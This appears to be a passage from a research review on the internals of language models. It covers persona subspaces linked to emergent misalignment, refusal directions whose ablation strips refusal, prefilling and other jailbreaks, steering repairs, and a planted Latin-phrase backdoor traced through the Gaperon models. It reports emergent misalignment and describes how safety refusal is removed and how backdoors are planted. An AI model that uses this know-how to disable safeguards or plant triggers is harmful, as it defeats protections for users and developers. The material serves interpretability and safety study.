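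Removing this persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These experiments are strong evidence that a structure already in the model can produce broad misalignment. They don't show whether the structure came from pretraining or post-training, because Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already been through both.

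Another problem with the removal experiment is that the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The intervention may have blocked bad behavior of any kind, leaving none to spread. Removing the subspace once fine-tuning was finished reduced misalignment by about a third, so misalignment in a finished model may not depend on that subspace alone.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models on answers written in an openly evil character. This caused much more misalignment than training on ordinary wrong advice, which had almost no effect, and it did less damage to the models' general knowledge. The result shows that a character can carry over to new subjects. It does less to explain why bad advice alone would bring out a character, because openly evil answers already display one.

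Vetter and colleagues searched for web documents that activate the features, to learn where the features came from. Many of the documents were about villains or domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same material caused misalignment in up to 10.8% of answers. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, in which case the question-and-answer format would be important.

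### Explanations without a character

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation from the geometry of features. A model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. If training pushes an activation by an amount *ε* along one unit-length direction *d*<sub>1</sub>, its projection on another, *d*<sub>2</sub>, changes by

$$\varepsilon\,\langle d_1,d_2\rangle$$

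If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving an activation by 10 along one also moves it by 3 along the other. As Vetter and colleagues summarize the proposal, fine-tuning data is especially likely to cause emergent misalignment if its features lie close to toxic ones. If so, filtering out that data should reduce the misalignment.

Both accounts often predict the same thing, because features with related meanings may also have similar directions. Their predictions differ for data that activates features near the toxic ones but suggests nothing bad about its author. Such data should cause misalignment if geometry is the reason, but not if the model is inferring a character. The educational code comes close to the opposite test, since the answers stay the same and only the apparent motive changes. The results favored the persona account in GPT-4o but not in Nadaf's Qwen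 models. The GPT-4o result isn't decisive, because changing the request also changes which features are active.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) instead ask why a model doesn't simply learn the narrow task. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Soligo's group found that narrow and broad misalignment have distinct linear representations, and that fine-tuning arrives at the broad one by default. Either a shared character or nearby features could make the broad solution easier to learn. If a separate narrow solution is available, a model without the persona subspace should still be able to learn to give bad medical advice, but Nadaf's model did not. The narrow solution may also need the subspace, or ordinary fine-tuning may not find that solution. The narrow solution differs from conditional misalignment, in which a cue brings back bad behavior on many subjects.

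### Misbehavior near the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for 822 test prompts lay from the average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This somewhat overstates the relationship, because they reported the best layer for each combination and grouped prompts before plotting them. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning makes a model equally evil on all prompts.

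They also compared fine-tuning with an evil system prompt. With the prompt, the correlation averaged only −0.08, but it varied widely between models. It was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, where it was almost the same as after fine-tuning. A persona that becomes stronger in some contexts than in others could also produce the distance effect, so the result is mainly evidence against an all-or-nothing persona.

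Their evidence on directions fits the persona account less well. In Olmo, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, at −0.04. Nadaf had found strong agreement, at 0.90, between three misaligned models, all trained on advice. The medical advice and insecure code directions could still share a persona feature, because each direction contains everything that changed in fine-tuning, including the format of the answers.

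That doesn't explain what happened when Li and colleagues removed these directions from the model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. Removing the same direction can therefore improve one fine-tuned model and make another worse, even when both started from the same weights.

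## Testing whether a direction causes the change: refusal and jailbreaks

To test whether a direction causes a behavior, researchers remove the direction to see whether the behavior changes, and add it to see whether the behavior appears. They have run both tests most often on refusal, because refusals are fairly easy to recognize and jailbreaks provide existing cases of a model switching from refusing to complying.

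### The single refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at each template token between the user's request and the answer. They then kept the difference vector that worked best on another 32 requests of each kind.

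Call that vector *r*, and call the same vector scaled to length 1 *r̂*. Adding the direction to an activation *x* means

$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha r$$

where *α* sets the strength (1 in their experiments). Removing it means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$x\leftarrow x-(\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

For example, if *r̂* is (0.6, 0.8) and *x* is (5, 5), the projection is 7. Ablation subtracts (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of zero. Ablation subtracts more from activations with larger projections, while addition shifts every activation by the same amount. Arditi and colleagues added *r* at all tokens in one layer, and ablated its direction at all tokens in every layer.

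Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the poses could strain the body.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal, meaning that removing it stops refusal and adding it produces refusal. Neither result settles what normally leads the model to refuse, since an intervention can trigger a behavior in a different way from its usual cause.

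Their data also contain a sign that some models have a second way to refuse. They edited the weights so that the models could no longer write along the direction, then gave them harmful test requests. Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of these without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Both models could still refuse without the direction. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

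### Controls

A large push in any direction can disturb a model, so the first control is a push of equal size in a random direction. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), steering Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for harmfulness at first appeared to reverse 23% of the model's judgments, but it reversed none in a rerun with matched sizes and a random control.

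Activation patching also needs a harmless control. If copying an activation from a harmful prompt restores refusal, the investigator should copy one from a harmless prompt into the same place. If that also restores refusal, the harmful content of the first patch can't be the reason.

The third control is that the direction must also work on held-out prompts, which were not used to find it. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, fitted directions to ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions. They point out that perfect separation of the categories proves nothing here, because a linear classifier will always achieve it with so few prompts in so many dimensions.

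The output must also stay coherent, because a model that writes gibberish has stopped refusing without complying. Reblitz-Richardson tried to remove refusal from GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, using a direction averaged over its written reasoning. Refusals disappeared in 88% of cases, but only because the text had become incoherent. A direction taken from the end of the prompt left the text coherent but reversed only 4% of held-out refusals.

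The method for scoring refusals also needs checking. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, labeled 50 answers from a reasoning model by hand and compared the labels with two automatic methods. A list of typical refusal phrases caught only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier caught 84%. An investigator who used the phrase list would count many refusals as successful jailbreaks.

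### Where one direction is not enough

In later experiments, removing a single direction reduced refusal much more in some models than in others. When Reblitz-Richardson removed one by editing the weights at one layer, refusal of held-out harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The effect may also depend on model size. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction was enough in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more.

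Even within one model, the result can depend on how the direction is removed. Reblitz-Richardson removed the same direction from OLMo-3's weights in one test and from the activations at one layer's output in another. In the activation test, 17 of 100 harmful requests changed from refusal to compliance and 33 changed from compliance to refusal. Five random directions of the same size changed none. The direction therefore matters, but removing it from the activations increased refusal on balance.

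One possible reason is that a projection of zero isn't always neutral. Suppose harmless requests have an average projection of −6 and harmful ones −2. Ablation sets both to zero, which is further toward the harmful end than either average. In such a case, setting the projection to the harmless average would be a fairer test.

Although a single vector can remove refusal, no single component seems to produce that direction. In OLMo-3, the most important attention head accounted for 11.7% of the measured contribution from heads, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of what the model wrote at the point of decision.

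### Cones of directions

Difference in means finds one vector per layer and token. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) instead used an optimizer to search for vectors with the desired effects. Adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and the chance of refusal had to rise steadily with the strength of the added vector. Removing the vector had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

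Removing the resulting directions did less damage. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference in means cut the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimized direction cut it to 56.7. Some of the original direction's side effects therefore came from components of the average that refusal did not depend on.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for sets of perpendicular vectors *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>*N*</sub> in which every combination

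$$r=\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_Nb_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

also controls refusal. Such a set of combinations is a cone. They found cones of several dimensions, each containing infinitely many refusal directions.

A cone can appear even when the model has only one refusal mechanism. For example, a model might refuse whenever the projection of its activations onto a single refusal direction exceeds 6, and a harmful request might bring that projection to 10. Removing a direction at 45 degrees to the refusal direction halves the projection to 5, so the model complies. Two perpendicular directions can each lie at 45 degrees to the refusal direction, on opposite sides of it. Both would pass the test, and so would every direction between them.

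For this reason, Wollschläger and colleagues' stricter test, representational independence, is more informative. Two directions pass if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected, including in later layers. Perpendicular directions can fail because later layers can combine them. The researchers still found several refusal directions that passed, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are.

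### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some refusals concerned dangerous content or hate speech, while others concerned requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a human being. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

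Steering along any of the 11 refusal directions had much the same effect. As the strength increased, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. Ablating a direction distinguished the kinds of refusal better. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal broadly.

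Geometry can explain much of this contrast. Most of the directions overlap, so pushing an activation along one also moves it along the others, and a stronger push can compensate for partial overlap. But if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, ablating the first from an activation that lies entirely along the second leaves 87% of the activation's length. Steering can therefore make different directions look interchangeable, so tests of whether two behaviors share a cause should also include ablation.

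Directions can affect how a model refuses as well as whether it does. Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests while Gemma-2-9B responded to questions about the system prompt, which it already declined to answer. The model still refused more than 80% of the time and its text stayed coherent, but words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions. Recording only whether the model refused would have missed this difference. The test used only ten prompts, but the difference appeared in all of them.

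Their ablations partly separated the two kinds of refusal. Removing 250 SAE features associated with harmful content cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusal of system-prompt questions at 100%. Removing 250 features associated with questions about the model cut refusal of those questions to 35% and barely affected refusal of harmful requests. But this second drop was mostly a change of style, because the model replaced many formal refusals with vague deflections and disclosed little more than before.

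### Representing harm without refusing

All these directions come from comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so the comparison doesn't separate harmfulness from refusal. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025. According to the summary in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), they found a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the request and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Under a jailbreak, the two signals can diverge.

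A jailbreak could work by making the model represent a harmful request as harmless, or by stopping the model from refusing a request it still represents as harmful. The second seems common. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

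Ifebi and colleagues found signs of both failures when they translated or otherwise altered 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. They sorted the languages into four tiers by the amount of training text available. In the top three tiers, probes distinguished harmful requests from matched harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.85. But Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused in only 31% of the language-alteration combinations in the third tier, compared with 75% in the second. Probes could detect the harm in the third tier, but the activations often did not reach far enough along the refusal direction. In two languages of the lowest tier, the probes performed close to chance in late layers.

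They interpret the drop between the second and third tiers as a threshold in refusal. That fits the simple thermostat, but there are only four broad tiers, and the amount of training text may differ greatly between them. Refusal could therefore change smoothly with the amount of training text and still show the same drop.

A readable signal also may not influence the decision. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 by exchanging activations within 42 pairs of closely matched requests, one acceptable and one not. The exchange covered one direction related to morality at first, and eventually 16. Exchanging 16 directions reproduced 66% of the full exchange's effect on the model's moral judgment, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Refusal seemed to depend on a narrow signal of harm and to be unaffected by much of what the model used to judge right and wrong. The sample was small, and the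 one confidence interval reported for the gap includes zero. The gap did not appear in Llama-3.1-8B, where the figures were 79% for judgment and 85% for refusal.

### A jailbreak tested against its controls

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), a single-author study, shows how much controls can change a conclusion. It examines prefilling, a class of attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer. Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Prefilling reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter model.

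A probe at the end of the prompt gave the harmful requests that Qwen answered under the attack an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The attack couldn't have lowered this score, because it adds text after the prompt and a transformer's activations at one token don't depend on later tokens. But the high score shows that Qwen represented these requests as strongly harmful and still answered them. Under a weaker version of the attack, Qwen still refused 41 of 70 requests, and the harm score helped predict which ones, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72.

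Kwon then tried to restore refusal while the attack was in place. The first attempt replaced the activation at the start of the answer with the average from harmful prompts, and refusal returned to 100%. The average from harmless prompts also restored it to 100%, at every layer, so the first result does not prove that a harm signal was missing there. Both patches disrupted the continuation that the attack had set up, and the model defaulted to refusing.

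Adding only the harm direction during the answer restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same size. The difference is 34 percentage points (confidence interval 22 to 46). Individual random directions restored refusal in 0% to 60% of cases, so a comparison with just one of them could have made the harm direction look much more effective than a random one, or less effective.

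A direction computed from 200 other prompts also restored refusal in 42% of 100 held-out requests, compared with 13% for random directions. Adding the direction only during the answer made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests. Adding it during the prompt as well raised that to 40%, probably because the harmless prompts then registered as harmful.

### The first half of the answer

Kwon next varied when the harm direction was added. Adding it over the first half of an 18-token answer, including the supplied opening, restored refusal in 42% of cases, as often as adding it throughout. Adding it over the second half restored refusal in only 6%, even at double strength. Compliance therefore becomes hard to reverse at an early point in the answer, as the theory of critical windows would suggest.

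The share of refusals restored rose steeply with the strength of the intervention. Intervening at half the usual strength throughout the answer restored no refusals, while the usual strength restored 41%. In a separate comparison, one and a half times the usual strength restored 74%, and at double strength the text became incoherent. This pattern is consistent with a threshold on a continuous quantity and doesn't require two separate internal states.

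Kwon got better results with a different vector, the average activation early in ordinary refusals minus the average early in the attacked answers. Adding it during the attack restored refusal in 74% of held-out cases, and the text stayed coherent. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. Refusal of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The same procedure restored refusal in 69% of cases in Phi-3-mini, a model from another company.

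Kwon describes this as restoring a whole state rather than adding a single direction. But the difference between two averages is a direction, computed here from what the model does when it refuses instead of from the harmfulness of the request. So the result is good evidence that a direction can reverse this switch, as long as it comes from the right contrast and the right part of the answer.

The attack may not act on refusal specifically. Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the supplied opening, which raised refusal from 3% to 24%. In a matched control that blocked the same amount of attention to other tokens, refusal was 1%. In the base version of the model, which has no safety training, blocking attention to the opening cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control had no effect. The attack thus relies largely on the model's ordinary tendency to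 continue text consistently, and safety training mainly affects what the model does when that tendency weakens.

A detector can't identify an attack only from a fall in the projection onto the harm direction. At the start of the answer, the projection was 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it, but a completely harmless opening, used as a control, lowered it further, to −0.82. The projection was following the words at that position, so its fall under the attack doesn't show that refusal was switched off.

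### When written reasoning carries the decision

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so a decision to refuse can also appear in that text. Yang and colleagues tested this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with 100 harmful requests that the model always refused. They steered the model away from refusal and changed what happened to the reasoning.

| Steering | Written reasoning | Complied |
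|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

In the last row, the changed reasoning alone reversed almost half of the refusals, with no intervention on the activations. An investigator who looks only for a hidden state in the activations would miss this effect.

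The comparison between 39% and 70% is less clear. Yang and colleagues take it as evidence that the original reasoning makes steering less effective. But the table doesn't include a run where the reasoning is removed without steering, so removing the reasoning could account for some of the increase by itself. The steered results also vary by layer, the figures are for the best layer, and there is no comparison with a random direction.

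Reblitz-Richardson found that inserted reasoning could make GPT-OSS-20B refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. Reasoning that presented a harmless request as harmful produced refusal in all seven cases tried. Reasoning that excused a harmful request produced compliance in six of ten cases, and in five of ten when repeated. These samples are tiny, but they help explain why a direction from the end of the prompt had so little effect on that model, since whether it would refuse was still undecided when the reasoning began.

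### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

An average direction describes what many jailbreaks have in common, so it may not explain why a particular one worked. Kumar and Ahuja developed LOCA (short for "local, causal") to explain individual jailbreaks. LOCA takes a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that the model answers, then looks for the smallest set of changes to the jailbreak's activations that makes the model refuse again.

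Because the two prompts differ in length, the method first stretches or shrinks the original request so that each jailbreak token has a partner. It then scores every combination of a token *i* and an SAE feature direction *v*:

$$d(i,v)=\big(\nabla_{h_i}\mathrm{KL}(p_o\,\|\,p_j)\cdot v\big)\,\big((h'_i-h_i)\cdot v\big)$$

Here *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the jailbreak's activation, *h′*<sub>*i*</sub> is the corresponding activation from the refused request, and KL measures how far the prediction for the first answer token after the jailbreak, *p*<sub>*j*</sub>, is from the prediction after the refused request, *p*<sub>*o*</sub>. Like the feature scores of Dupre la Tour and Mossing, this score is a linear estimate. It estimates how much a patch would change the KL divergence, so a negative score means that the patch should bring the two predictions closer together.

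LOCA applies the patch with the lowest score, changing the activation only along that one feature. It then recalculates all the scores, since one patch can alter the effect of another, and repeats the process until the model's most likely first token matches the original refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, this took an average of six to eight patches in early layers. Two earlier methods usually failed even with 20 patches.

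The locations of the patches suggest how refusal develops through the layers. In early layers of Llama, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's request. In middle layers, it increasingly changed punctuation and the template tokens after the request, where other researchers had found the refusal direction.

In one case, the jailbreak was a claim that Llama was operating in a privileged mode. Two patches at layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature for harmless requests to write code. This suggests the jailbreak had made the request look less harmful and more like a programming task. The explanation at layer 3 was harder to follow. It took five patches, and the last one restored refusal by strengthening a feature that normally responds to harmless questions.

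There are two reasons for caution. First, matching the first token doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer is a refusal, and Kumar and Ahuja report cases where this shortcut fails. Second, Llama's autoencoder has more than 125,000 features, so a 100-token jailbreak offers over 12 million possible patches. A few of them might change the first token without having much to do with why the jailbreak worked. Running the same search with a harmless prompt in place of the refused one would show how easily that happens.

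### Collateral damage

An intervention that restores refusal may be a poor repair if it also blocks harmless requests. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PatchBench*, using 400 harmful answers that eight open models gave, 50 per model. For each harmful request, they generated 19 variants with the same intent, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten similar but harmless requests. Five of the harmless requests had the same structure as the harmful one, and five reused its most alarming words in an innocent question.

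The paper tests four repairs on four of the models. It calls them "activation patching", but all four are forms of steering. AST adds a refusal direction to every prompt. CAST adds it only when the prompt's activations match a certain pattern, AdaSteer adjusts the direction's strength according to a harm signal, and AlphaSteer learns a correction meant not to affect ordinary requests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, including the change in its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

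| Repair | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbors answered | Change in MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |

CAST left the MMLU score almost unchanged, but the model stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless neighbors. Exam questions probably rarely match the pattern that activates CAST, but harmless questions with a suspicious word or format often do. A general benchmark can therefore miss damage to behaviors close to the one the repair is meant to change.

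The damage also depends on the model. In Gemma-3-4B, AST reduced the share of harmless neighbors answered from 98.8% to 28.4%, while AlphaSteer reduced it only to 94.8%. But AlphaSteer raised refusal of harmful requests to only 65.8%, compared with 87.1% for AST.

The harmless requests that a repair blocks can show what its direction responds to. AlphaSteer on Llama rarely blocked harmless questions for their alarming words but often blocked ones structured like harmful requests. Canesse and colleagues suggest that it had generalized from the form of the request. Anyone who claims to have found a harm direction should therefore test it on harmless requests that share the wording of harmful ones and on others that share their structure, because a direction for wording or structure could restore refusal as well as one for harm.

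## Tracing a backdoor trigger through the model

A planted trigger is easier to trace than a refusal or a persona, because the researcher knows which words cause the switch and can run the same prompt with and without them. In an unusually complete example, researchers at Inria, a French computer science institute, planted a Latin phrase in the Gaperon models and have since traced its effect from the input to the first French word in the output.

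In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) inserted a three-word phrase into 25,600 passages of pretraining text. Each passage began in English and switched to French after the phrase, often mid-sentence. A second Latin phrase marked a switch to German. Each passage appeared only once in training, and trigger tokens made up about 0.000025% of the 8-billion-parameter model's training text. Even so, that model switched to French in 98.9% of tests when the researchers added the phrase to new English documents. The rate was 91.2% in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and 99.3% in the largest (24 billion).

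A trigger may fail if too few training passages contain it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) also tried Apertus, a model family whose training data contained a similar German trigger in only 50 conversations, repeated twice. In early tests, the trigger did not work reliably.

A change of language is harmless, so the developers could release the models publicly. It is also easy to measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) uses a switch from English to German partly because researchers can test for it during pretraining, before any fine-tuning.

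### Three runs and a recovery score

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model with activation patching. They measured the model's preference for French by the logit difference, which is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones:

$$LD=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t\in F}\text{logit}(t)-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t\in E}\text{logit}(t)$$

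Of the method's three runs, the clean one, despite its name, is the run with the trigger. In the corrupted run, noise replaces the vectors for the trigger's nine tokens, and the model goes back to preferring English. The patched run then restores one component's clean activation. The recovery score measures how far this brings back the preference for French:

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}\times 100\%$$

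Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1.72 in the patched run. The patch has closed 3.72 of a gap of 6, so the recovery is 62%.

The reverse experiment starts from the clean run and replaces one activation with its corrupted version. The mitigation score is 100% minus the recovery. If the logit difference in the example fell to −2.6, the mitigation would be 110%, meaning the replacement pushed the model further from French than corrupting the trigger did.

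In the real model, the median logit difference was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.5 with the same nine tokens in random order. Every scrambled prompt scored below every triggered prompt. The logit difference is a graded measure, so a pass/fail threshold in the scoring can't have caused this gap. But testing only two conditions doesn't show how steeply the preference would rise between them.

In the corrupted run, noise made the model write repeated characters, code fragments or other gibberish in six of ten cases, which is a poor stand-in for ordinary English. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated the main measurements with common words such as "the" and "of" in place of the trigger tokens. The results agreed to within about three percentage points in the middle and late layers, but not in the earliest layer tested.

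### Assembling the phrase in the early layers

The model predicts the next word from the activation at the last token, so information about the whole phrase has to reach that token. To find out when it does, Kulumba and colleagues restored the last token's clean activation in one layer at a time. Recovery rose along an S-shaped curve from layer 3 to layer 7, most steeply at layers 4 and 5. Restoring all nine trigger tokens gave nearly 100% recovery from the first layer, so the information was present from the start but spread over several tokens.

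Only attention heads can move information about the trigger between token positions. Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately, and none recovered more than about 3% of the trigger's effect. The ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. Every head's effect was close to zero when the trigger tokens were scrambled, so these heads respond to the phrase and not just to its tokens. The ten heads likely leave most of the effect unexplained in part because heads in later layers build on what earlier heads have written, so patching a single head leaves the others with corrupted input.

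The starting point of this stage is also uncertain. Restoring the last token at layer 3 recovered only 1% of the effect when noise replaced the trigger, but 47% when common words did. The noise apparently disrupted the heads in the next few layers so badly that they couldn't use the restored activation.

The order of the words matters less than the order of the tokens inside them. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model switched to French when Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the three words, labeled A, B and C.

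| Word order | Switched to French |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C B A (reversed) | 69.8% |

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that some heads first combine the tokens of each word, and that the model then adds up the contributions of the three words. A sum is the same in any order, which would explain why the four rearrangements worked almost as well as the original. But the reversed phrase should then have worked too, so position must play some part. They suggest that the reversed order conflicts with the input that later heads need at each position. The result is encouraging for anyone searching for an unknown trigger, because the exact phrase isn't the only input that causes the switch.

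### A signal that language probes miss

Between layers 8 and 30, the signal seems to travel along the residual stream at the last token. To test whether the switch depends on this position, Kulumba and colleagues replaced its activation with the corrupted version, again one layer at a time. Doing this at any layer removed the preference for French, with mitigation of over 100% using noise and around 95% using common words. They conclude that the whole circuit passes through a single position.

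Part of that result follows from the setup. Every prompt ended with the trigger, so a replacement in the first layers destroys the trigger's last token. In the final layers, the model predicts the next word from that token's position alone. The informative layers are those in between, where attention heads could have fetched the trigger again from the earlier tokens but evidently did not fetch enough to restore French. They do fetch some of it, however. When Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to the trigger tokens in only the last layers, nothing changed, but as they extended the block back toward layer 17, the trigger's effect gradually weakened.

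They also trained a probe at every layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, they put the probability of French near zero through most of the middle and late layers, especially layers 17 to 26, and near one only at the end. So the probes did not detect a signal that the switch depended on.

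Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a detour in which the signal travels in directions perpendicular to the one that normally separates French from English. They caution, however, that when they computed the French direction separately for each of the 30 sentence pairs, the results agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, the directions differed so much that their average means little, so there is no stable French direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. The failure of the probes is a solid result, but the geometric explanation for it is much less certain.

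A simpler possible explanation is that the probe learned to recognize the language of the text so far, not the language of the next word. In the training sentences, the two were the same. In a triggered prompt, the text so far is English with a little Latin, and only the next word will be French, so such a probe would correctly output "English". Probes trained on translation requests, where English text leads to a French answer, could distinguish between the two explanations.

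Some probes can detect the signal. Antoun and colleagues found individual SAE features at layer 15 that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but they used the trigger to find those features. An investigator who knew only that the output sometimes switched to French, and who built a probe from ordinary French text, would probably have missed the signal.

### The last MLP turns the signal into French

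Restoring the output of the MLP in layer 31, the last layer, had the largest single effect, recovering 62% of the preference for French. The next largest effect, 22%, came from the attention heads in layer 17, but it varied greatly between prompts. Turning those heads off did not reliably stop the switch, and Kulumba and colleagues leave the heads' role unresolved.

Recovery scores aren't shares of a total, so Kulumba and colleagues are wrong to add 62% and 22% and treat the remaining 16% as the share of everything else. Restoring any one of the 26 MLPs in layers 5 to 30 weakened the preference for French by 5% to 20%, so their scores alone add up to −130% or lower. These scores are negative because a clean output doesn't fit with the corrupted activations around it, not because the MLPs suppress French. The 62% does show that the last MLP can write most of the French preference by itself,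 once it has received the signal.

All these measurements concern the first token after the trigger, so they explain how the French starts but not how it continues for a paragraph. Once the model has written a few French words, those words may be enough to keep it in French without the trigger. A researcher could test this by deleting the Latin phrase's stored keys and values after the first French sentence and checking whether the model returns to English.

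### Heads shared with ordinary French

The trigger might have its own machinery, or it might take over the machinery that the model uses for French anyway. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compares the two in all three sizes of Gaperon. To find trigger heads, its researchers took each head's average output with the real trigger, copied it into runs with a fake Latin phrase, and measured how much more probable the right French word became. To find ordinary language heads, they did the same without any trigger, copying from runs with a French context into runs with an English one. They then compared the ten strongest heads on each list, using the Jaccard index:

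$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the two lists of ten heads had five in common. Together they contained 15 different heads, so the index was 5/15, or 0.33. Across model sizes and languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01.

Random lists are a weak baseline, though, because some heads may strongly affect the next word in almost any task and would appear on both lists whatever the trigger did. A better comparison would use the top heads for an unrelated task. The shared heads' outputs provide more specific evidence. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average output of the most strongly shared head was fairly similar whether the French came from the trigger or from a French context (cosine similarity 0.37), while its outputs for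 French and German were nearly unrelated. In most of the other cases, the match within a language was closer, up to 0.80.

Ablating the shared heads made German continuations less predictable to the model, both with the trigger and in ordinary German text. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models backup mechanisms for French. If so, the shared heads take part in the French switch but aren't necessary for it.

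Dubiński and colleagues, writing about other backdoors, cite the overlap as a possible reason why triggered behavior is hard to remove, since removing shared parts would also damage normal behavior. The German results fit that explanation. The French results suggest that removing the shared parts may instead change very little.

The two studies also differ on where the important heads are. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the strongest trigger heads in the head comparison were mostly in the upper third of the network, including layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found little positive effect from attention in those layers. The methods differ in what they used in place of the trigger (fake Latin phrases or noise) and in what they measured (the probability of one correct word or the average preference for French), and either difference could contribute to the disagreement. Running both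 methods on the same prompts would settle this.

### Features that detect the trigger but don't control it

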